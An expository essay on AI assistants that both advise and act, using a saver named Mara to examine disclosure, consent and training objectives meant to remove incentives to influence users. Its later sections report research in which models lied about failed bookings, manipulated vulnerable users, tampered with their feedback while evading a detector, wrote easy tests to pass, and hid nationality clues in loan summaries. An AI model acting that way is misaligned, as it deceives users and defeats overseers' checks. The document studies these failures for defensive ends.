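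A human adviser makes sense for a pension or a house, but probably not for a gain of £820. For that amount, a different provider's model looks like the best compromise, provided that Mara is careful about what she gives it. If she pastes in the first assistant's recommendation and asks whether it is sound, the second model starts from the first one's list. She would do better to give it only the facts about her savings, debts and plans, then compare the two answers.

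She should also choose the second model herself. An "independent review" that the first developer selects and pays for has the same weakness as an independent person whom the doctor invites.

People already consult several sources in this way for some decisions. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, point out that nobody would spend their savings on a house after one brief conversation with the estate agent. Buyers also consult websites, relatives and a lawyer, but patients often decide about an operation after a single conversation with a doctor.

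The proposal for medicine has four stages. A doctor first discusses the patient's goals. The patient then talks to an AI system for as long as she likes. The system writes a report of her questions and anything she seems not to have understood, and the doctor discusses those points with her before taking the final consent. The AI gives much of the advice but can neither accept the patient's consent nor operate. The doctor still both advises and acts, but someone else could check the record of the patient's doubts.

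### How to tell whether two models share a bias

A second copy of a model doesn't provide an independent opinion, even when its answer differs from the first copy's. Answers can differ simply because models usually generate words partly at random. Both copies were trained on the same data and ratings, so if training taught one to treat accessible money as a temptation, it taught the other too. They may also search the same websites and follow the same hidden instructions from the developer.

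Switching to a model from another provider helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. In the writing experiment, the three models that exaggerated people's political opinions also pushed in the same direction.

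A reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether it shares the adviser's bias. Take 1,000 invented savers for whom easy access is clearly better, and suppose the assistant wrongly recommends the locked account to 200 of them. Now compare two reviewers, each of which is also wrong about 200 of the 1,000:

| Reviewer | Repeats the assistant's error | Catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors independently | 40 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
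| Mostly makes the same errors | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

Both reviewers are 80% accurate, but the first catches eight times as many bad recommendations. A developer can find out which kind of reviewer it has by counting the errors the two models share on cases like these. Human advisers would have to decide the right answers beforehand, without seeing either model's answers, since two models that agree may both be wrong.

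Many cases, including Mara's, have no clearly right answer, so the developer should also change details that shouldn't matter. It could swap which bank pays the fee, reverse the order of the accounts, or write "lose" in place of "gain", and check whether both models' answers shift in the same direction. It could also plant an error by leaving the credit card out of a recommendation, then record how often the reviewer notices. A reviewer that catches most planted errors is worth having, even if it is a copy of the original model.

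### When an AI obtains consent for a surgeon

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested how the public judges consent obtained by different people or by an AI. 376 UK adults read about Robin, who needs a gallbladder removed, and all read the same conversation about the risks and alternatives. The researchers told some of them that Robin had talked to the surgeon who would operate, others that Robin had talked to a junior doctor who would not, and others that Robin had talked to an AI app called Consent-GPT.

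| Who obtained consent | At least somewhat agreed it was valid | At least somewhat satisfied with the process |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon who would operate | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| A junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |

Most people accepted the AI, though with less enthusiasm than they had for the doctors. Robin could use the app at any time for two weeks, but had ten minutes with either doctor on the morning of the operation. That difference should have helped the AI, so its lower ratings probably reflect doubts about the technology. On average, participants rated their trust in doctors for accurate medical advice at 8.4 out of 10, and in specialised medical AI at 4.1.

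The result for the surgeon matters more here because the surgeon advised Robin, took the consent and would perform the operation. People still judged that consent no less valid than consent given to a junior doctor. They seem to have worried more about whether Robin was dealing with a human than about whether the same person would both advise and operate.

That doesn't show combining the roles is harmless. The conversation was balanced and identical in every version, so nobody saw a surgeon use the conversation to steer a patient. The result does suggest that the public won't demand separation unprompted. A company that lets one assistant both advise and act may get few complaints, even if it heavily influences its customers.

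People cared about disclosure, whoever was responsible for it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a complication that nobody had mentioned beforehand, support for suing the hospital rose sharply in all three groups. The median rating, out of 100, went from 20 to 81 with the AI and from 10 to 75 with the surgeon.

### Disclosure as the cheaper remedy

Telling Mara about the fee is far easier than finding her another adviser, but it may protect her less than it seems to, or even make the advice worse.

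The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. The researchers disclosed the second incentive to only some students.

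Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the students didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Students discounted the advice more when they knew about the incentive, by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the students' estimates ended up slightly higher and less accurate, and the advisers earned more.

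Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or because they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. An AI model could presumably exaggerate without feeling entitled to. Suppose its developer tests thousands of messages and keeps the ones that get the most approvals. If customers become warier after reading about the fee, the surviving messages will be those that push hard enough to overcome that wariness, even if nobody at the company intended it.

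Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments in which people trusted advice less after learning of the adviser's conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it. After the disclosure, refusing the advice meant denying the adviser a payment or implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

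Mara may feel less awkward about disappointing software than a person, although some people become attached to their assistants. Either way, the remedies are easy to copy. The bank could disclose the fee on its own screen, where the assistant can't soften the wording, and give her a few days to cancel.

The notice should also state how the fee might affect the advice she has just read. In the bookshop, "Sponsored" labels and a warning didn't significantly reduce sponsored choices. "My developer earns £60 if you open this account and nothing if you keep your money accessible" would show her which way the advice might lean, but not how far.

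The strongest argument for disclosure may be its effect on advisers who can still turn down the money. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it. A developer that had to disclose the £60 to every customer might decide to charge the same for every account.

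### Developers' rules and what assistants do

The large AI companies have written rules about influence that apply whether an assistant only advises or also acts. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by other means that "bypass someone's rational agency." Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong.

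The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways of steering users with an agenda. This addresses Mara's problem more closely than a ban on manipulation would, because everything her assistant told her could be true.

Neither rule separates the roles. Both companies want their assistants to give useful advice and then act on the user's answer. The rules also give some control to businesses that build products on these models. Anthropic lets such a business restrict what Claude helps with, but not turn it against its users' basic interests. A bank could presumably have Claude discuss only the bank's own accounts. Claude would have no agenda of its own and could describe every account fairly, but Mara would still hear only about the bank's accounts from something that sounds like an independent adviser.

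Written rules also don't show how models behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's control over their own lives, including leaving important decisions to the user. In each of 500 tests of this last behaviour, an invented user asked the model to make a major life decision, promised to act on the answer, and gave a reason for wanting someone else to decide, such as stress. Another AI model scored each reply, deducting points for specified faults.

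The average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Models from the same company could differ just as much. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1-Mini scored 2.1%. Models typically expressed some hesitation about deciding for the user, then recommended a course of action anyway. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are well over a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

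Models that did well at leaving decisions to users didn't necessarily respect what those users valued. In another test, users stated an unusual priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and had to choose between that and something conventional like money. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25.1%, because they more often steered people towards the conventional benefit. If Mara said she wanted easy access simply because she liked being able to see the money, a model that refused to decide for her might still keep bringing up the £820.

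Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether their AI judge was biased. They scored 20 of the models again with three other judges, including models from Anthropic and Google, and the rankings hardly changed. Since all the judges might share a bias, they also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The original judge's ratings agreed moderately with the average human rating, and more closely than individual people's ratings did.

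The paper warns developers against treating the scores as targets. On the test of important decisions, for example, a model could raise its score by refusing to recommend anything, which would leave a stressed user with the same problem as a Victorian patient whose doctor can't mention an option. The benchmark also tests only the models' answers to single messages. A test of circular deference would have to continue the conversation until the user said "Yes, do that", give the model the means to act, and record whether it mentioned what it had left out before acting.

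## Training an assistant to have no stake in the answer

An assistant can have a stake in Mara's approval even if its developer takes no commissions. Developers train assistants partly by scoring their behaviour and strengthening whatever came before a high score, or reward. If approved requests earn reward, training also strengthens any behaviour that makes Mara more likely to approve. Several researchers have tried to design training objectives that leave out the reward for influencing approval.

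### How a request becomes worth producing

An assistant has an influence incentive when changing a person's preferences or requests would raise its score on its objective. This can happen without a fee and without anyone intending to manipulate users. Suppose an assistant gets one point whenever it carries out a request and the user is satisfied. It succeeds with 98% of requests for a five-year account, but with only 70% of requests for help dividing savings sensibly between a credit card, a boiler and a flat. If 30% of users ask for the account and the rest want help dividing their savings, the assistant averages 0.78 points per user. If a change in its wording raises the share asking for the account to 80%, it averages 0.92, although it has become no better at either task. Training will strengthen the new wording even if nobody at the company knows why it worked.

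*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. A personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction could shift the user towards giving high ratings, or towards simple preferences that are easy to satisfy.

In simulations, language models have learned to talk users out of requests they can't satisfy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such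 weather. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying but learned to discourage bookings instead.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to identify the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement, and it behaved well with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably miss this. The researchers chose settings where they expected influence to be rewarded, so the experiments don't show how often it would appear in ordinary training. But real users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them, so the simulated ratings are plausible.

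A bias can grow even when raters don't favour it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) attributes this to ratings showing which answer is better but not why. The researchers built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Another model, standing in for human raters, preferred the better answers. Training the first model further on those preferences raised the share of its answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Related experiments amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. The bias didn't grow when biased and unbiased answers were equally good.

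Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, but such a link could also arise by accident. If a model explained five-year accounts more clearly than easy-access ones, raters who cared only about clarity could teach it to recommend five-year accounts more often.

### A model in which preferences can change

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, so they have no way to represent an assistant that changes them. Carroll and colleagues start from a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a situation, acts, receives a score and moves to a new situation. They add the person's changing mind, which gives the model five parts:

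- States (S) describe the world outside the person, such as which account holds Mara's £20,000.
- Preference parameters (Θ) describe whatever in her mind affects how she judges the assistant's actions, including beliefs and emotions. The symbol θ stands for one possible setting.
- Actions (A) are the things the assistant can do, such as recommending an account or staying silent.
- The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of each possible next state and next θ, given the current ones and the assistant's action.
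- The reward functions, one for each θ, give the score that a person with those preferences would assign to a step.

A single action can therefore change Mara's money, her preferences or both. She may score the same transfer differently before and after the conversation, so the designer also has to choose which scores the assistant adds up.

One natural choice is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recall Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can influence him or do nothing. The first influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when it happens. It also changes those preferences, so he scores every later influence at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, constant influence over H steps earns:

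−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The total is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three, so influence scores higher whenever there are more than two steps. Over ten steps the total is 800. The same ten steps would total −1,000 under Bob's original preferences, but this objective uses those preferences only once.

A score lower than −100 might better reflect how strongly the original Bob would object, but it would only delay the problem. With −10,000, influence would still win from the 102nd step. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting the original Bob increase his objection as the number of steps grows, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep doing this forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is doubtful.

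Carroll and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a more sympathetic case. Diana is too tired to exercise and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but after it does, she feels energised and is glad it did. A designer who wants the AI to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana has to add a judgement about which changes are acceptable.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

The number of future steps whose rewards count is called the optimisation horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long horizons for a simple class of cases, in which one action permanently changes a person's preferences and its effects are predictable. Compare the best average reward available without the change, as the old preferences score it, with an average reward available after it, as the new preferences score it. If the second is higher, then over a long enough horizon every optimal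 policy will make the change. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

Changing a user's preferences lowers the assistant's reward once but raises it at every later step. If persuading Mara to prefer simple products lost the assistant 30 points in a tedious conversation but earned it 2 extra points a month, the assistant would recover the loss after 15 months. An assistant that people keep for years therefore has more reason to change their preferences than one they use for an afternoon.

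A short horizon does help in some ways. An assistant whose rewards stop after one conversation has no incentive to spend six months making Mara distrust easy-access accounts, and it gets no reward for influence that takes 15 months to produce a benefit.

But a short horizon can also hide the later harm of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A system rewarded only for the next click will choose that headline, whereas a longer horizon would count the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait. Similarly, an assistant rewarded as soon as Mara said yes would lose nothing when her boiler failed in the third year. And even the shortest horizon leaves room for persuasion, because a single message can contain a hard sell.

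### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to any person whom an AI might influence.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Ignoring how she feels now | Rewards replacing her preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy |
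| Final reward | The person's at the end | Holding her to views she has since revised | Ignores her earlier objections, so influencing Bob wins even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Letting new preferences justify the influence that created them | Can hold her to old views, or make her miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Both of the problems that initial reward and real-time reward cause when natural change is healthy | Ignores improvements that only the AI could bring about, and can still reward harmful influence |
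| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, provided the AI leaves her preferences to develop as they would have without it | All influence on her preferences | Rules out good influence, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, counting only the next step | Plans that need several steps | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Rewarding preferences that the designer considers harmful | Someone must choose the set, and satisfying it may still change her for the worse |
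| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach | Leaving her worse off than inaction would, by any of those sets | Often permits only inaction |

An assistant can change someone's preferences while working only for the original ones. In the example from Parfit, the would-be poet originally gives a high score to being a poet, so following his original preferences means making him one. He then scores each further step at −10, but those scores don't count.

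Common training methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already affected them.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should regulate how AI systems shape preferences, since some influence is unavoidable. Besides the endorsement condition described earlier, they want changes in preferences to be coherent, grounded in good evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering. This approach fits cases like Diana's better than a ban on influence would. A designer would still have to decide how much influence each condition allows, which is the kind of judgement the eight objectives were supposed to settle.

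### Comparing the assistant with inaction

Two of the objectives in the table refer to what would have happened without the AI, and ParetoUD uses the same comparison to judge outcomes. Carroll and colleagues define this no-action baseline in three steps:

1. Imagine a policy that does nothing at every step. The person's preferences may still change, because she gets older, talks to friends or sees advertisements. The probabilities of all the courses her preferences might take are their natural evolution.
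2. A policy influences her if it makes those probabilities different.
3. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences her.

Suppose 20% of savers like Mara would come to want a locked account within a month without an assistant, and 60% would with one. The assistant has influenced savers as a group, even though some would have wanted the account anyway. If it could have scored just as well on its training objective without influencing them, the objective didn't give it an incentive to do so. This comparison applies to a whole policy, unlike the counterfactual test described earlier, which applies to one person's request.

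The definition includes accidental influence. An objective that rewarded an AI for acting as randomly as possible would count as creating an incentive for influence if the random actions happened to change people's preferences, even though the objective had nothing to do with those preferences. This is a broad use of "incentive", but it is useful for Mara, who can end up with the wrong account whether or not the influence is accidental.

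Someone also has to decide what counts as inaction. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. For Mara, inaction could mean having no assistant at all, or having one that doesn't answer when she asks about her savings. A plain table of accounts might be a fairer comparison, though it would already be a form of advice.

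ParetoUD is meant to permit good influence by requiring that it be "unambiguously desirable". A policy passes if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. One passing policy beats another if it scores at least as high under all of these sets and higher under at least one. The designer picks a passing policy that no other beats.

The scores below are invented. Each column gives the verdict of a different Mara whom some policy of the assistant could produce.

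| What the assistant does | Mara who wants access | Mara who wants to lock money away | Mara who distrusts savings apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens an easy-access account | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| Locks £8,000 away and keeps the rest accessible | −1 | +5 | −2 |
| Locks all £20,000 away | −6 | +8 | −5 |

If only the first two versions of Mara were possible, the easy-access account would pass and beat inaction. But the third version scores it at −1, which leaves only inaction. That version counts even if it never exists, as long as the assistant could create it, perhaps by telling Mara frightening stories about stolen savings.

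The rule often permits only inaction because it rejects any action that a person would object to under any set of preferences they could come to hold, including sets that only terrible influence would produce. A more persuasive assistant could produce more of these sets, so it might have to refuse harmless requests that a less persuasive one could carry out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when the rule permits only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but it seems an odd reason to reject one that opens savings accounts.

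### Cutting the path through Mara's request

A different approach lets the assistant affect Mara's request but gives it no credit for the effect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use this approach for what they call delicate state, such as political beliefs. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. Mara's request also qualifies, because nobody can write down in advance what she ought to ask for, and an assistant that tried to control her answer could do her real damage.

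The method starts with a causal influence diagram of the situation, in which arrows show what affects what. In Mara's case, one path runs from the assistant's message through her request to the assistant's reward. Other paths bypass her request, such as the one from careful handling of the transfer to a reward for avoiding errors. The assistant can have an incentive to control her request only if a path runs through it to the reward. The method removes that path from the calculation and leaves the others.

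In symbols, let a be the message the assistant is considering and Z(a) the request that follows it. Ordinary training maximises a reward that depends on both, U(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective replaces the second part with Z(ā), the request that would have followed a default message, ā:

U(a, Z(ā))

Suppose the default is a plain comparison of the five-year and easy-access accounts, after which 20% of savers would ask for the five-year one. A hard sell would raise that to 60%. The assistant earns 10 points for completing a request for the five-year account and 4 for the easy-access account, perhaps because of a fee.

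| What the assistant does | Ask for the five-year account | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 20% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Hard sell | 60% | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Plain comparison and a more careful transfer, worth 1 extra point | 20% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Under ordinary training, the hard sell scores 2.4 points more than the plain comparison. Under the path-specific objective, it gets no extra points for talking Mara into the account, because the calculation uses the 20% figure in every row. The fee still counts toward the score, and the assistant still gains from handling the transfer well.

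The assistant can still respond to what she actually asks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a simulated agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path, which is now clear.

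An assistant with this objective has no reason to lead Mara to make her request, but if something it said did so anyway, it will carry out the request like any other. The objective removes a motive for circular deference but doesn't prevent it, so the assistant would still need a way to check where a request came from.

One drawback of the objective is that it would not reward the assistant for warning Mara about a firm without deposit protection, because the warning helps her mainly by changing what she requests. A developer could add a separate reward for accurate and complete advice, and have someone judge the advice without knowing what Mara chose. Without such a reward, an assistant trained to have no stake in her answer might have no reason to help her choose well.

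### Side effects and the need for a causal model

Removing the incentive is safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a simulation where a recommender chose articles for users, and users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

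Mara's request may not be very stable either. Writing assistants exaggerated people's political views without being told to, and people approved the results. The experiments on alignment tampering also suggest that an assistant rewarded only for clarity will still steer savers towards five-year accounts if the clearest explanations happen to favour them. Excluding the assistant's influence on the request from its reward doesn't prevent this, because rewarding clarity also rewards the bias.

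The method also needs an estimate of Z(ā), the request Mara would have made after the default message. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to get one. The designer can simulate the conversation under a trusted policy, predict how such requests usually develop, or hold the request fixed at its starting value. Holding it fixed is simplest but works badly for Mara, because she began with no request about five-year accounts. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the message the assistant actually sends, or the incentive will return.

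The method needs a causal model because a trial can't provide all the information it requires. A trial can show what savers request after a plain comparison or a hard sell, but not what would happen if the hard sell affected everything except the request, because no saver can hear the hard sell and then answer as if she hadn't. Suppose the assistant's explanation changes Mara's understanding of the accounts, which affects both her request and how well she manages her money afterwards. The objective should count the effect on how she manages her money and ignore the effect on her request. Separating the two requires assumptions about how her mind works, either stated directly or built into a simulation.

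Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. If her request is delicate but her beliefs about interest rates aren't, the assistant might still gain from changing those beliefs in ways that affect its reward by a route other than the request. If all her beliefs are delicate, it gets no reward for teaching her anything.

### Seeking approval for an action the assistant didn't take

Decoupled approval deals with a related problem, in which an assistant's action distorts the feedback on that same action. In Uesato and colleagues' method, the agent chooses two actions independently using the same policy, takes one, and asks for approval of the other. Training uses the feedback only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

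Suppose Mara's assistant can send a plain comparison or a hard sell. With a clear head, she would rate the comparison 6 and the hard sell 4. But reading the hard sell puts her in an agreeable mood that adds 5 points to any rating she gives.

| What Mara has just read | Her rating of the plain comparison | Her rating of the hard sell |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 6 | 4 |
| Hard sell | 11 | 9 |

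In ordinary training, she rates the message she has just read, so the comparison gets 6, the hard sell gets 9, and training favours the hard sell. Under decoupled approval, she is equally likely to be asked to rate either message, whichever one she has read. If the assistant sends each half the time, the comparison averages 8.5 and the hard sell 6.5. Her mood raises both averages by 2.5, so the gap is still the 2 points it would be if she had a clear head. Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever the distortion adds the same amount to every rating she might give.

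An experiment tested the idea in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its own score by moving them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, with no future rewards | 18% | 13.4 |
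| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring future rewards, and decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%. When the researchers penalised the ordinary agent each time a detector caught it tampering, it learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. The approval in these experiments came from a neural network, so the agent had no person to persuade.

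Persuasion is harder to remove than a good mood because it usually favours one option. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise the feedback on themselves. Suppose the hard sell adds 5 points to Mara's rating of it but nothing to her rating of the comparison. If the assistant sends each message half the time, the comparison averages 6 and the hard sell 6.5, so training again favours the hard sell.

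With these numbers, training will make the hard sell more common if the assistant already uses it in more than 40% of conversations, and rarer if it uses it in fewer. This fits the researchers' suggestion that decoupling might still work when such actions are rare enough. A developer would therefore do better to introduce decoupling before the assistant has learned the hard sell.

The proof also assumes that the approval would be accurate if nothing distorted it. But Mara might misjudge which message would help her, and a message she hasn't experienced is harder to judge than one she has. If the message she is rating contains its own persuasive arguments, it can also influence her as she reads it, whichever message came before.

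### What experiments on language models show so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested path-specific objectives or decoupled approval directly on a language model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tests a related method that rewards each step of a task only for its immediate results and for an overseer's judgement of whether it will be useful later. What happens later doesn't affect the reward for that step, so the model can't gain by setting up a trick in one step to exploit in the next.

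In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for software and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its code passed those tests and did badly on a separate set of good ones. With the new method, its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones, although the overseer gave the same feedback both times. The model with ordinary training resembles an assistant that first shapes what Mara asks for and then earns a reward for providing it.

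In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, but not with the new method, the model learned to hide clues to nationality in its summaries, for example by describing the same finances in a more doubtful tone.

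In the variation of the loan experiment most relevant to decoupled approval, the researchers let an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to score the summary. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval because the model in training could no longer coordinate with its later self. The model in training learned to plant clues in the summary that the copy would pick up, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, and never on the outcome.

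For Mara's assistant, that would mean having someone rate each recommendation before anyone knows whether she accepted it. The assistant would then gain nothing by priming her in March to agree to a locked account in April, as it would by telling her that people spend whatever savings they can reach. It could still gain by impressing the rater. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say their method leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval and can't prevent a model from telling people what they want to hear in a single answer. If Mara is the rater, the assistant could still gain from a hard sell that fits in one message.

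Researchers could test these methods directly by training several copies of an assistant on the same simulated savers, one with ordinary ratings and the others with a path-specific objective, decoupled approval or both. They would then run each copy through the bank trial suggested earlier and compare it with a plain table. The trial's check on how well savers understood the accounts would be essential, because an assistant that explained nothing could match the table perfectly.
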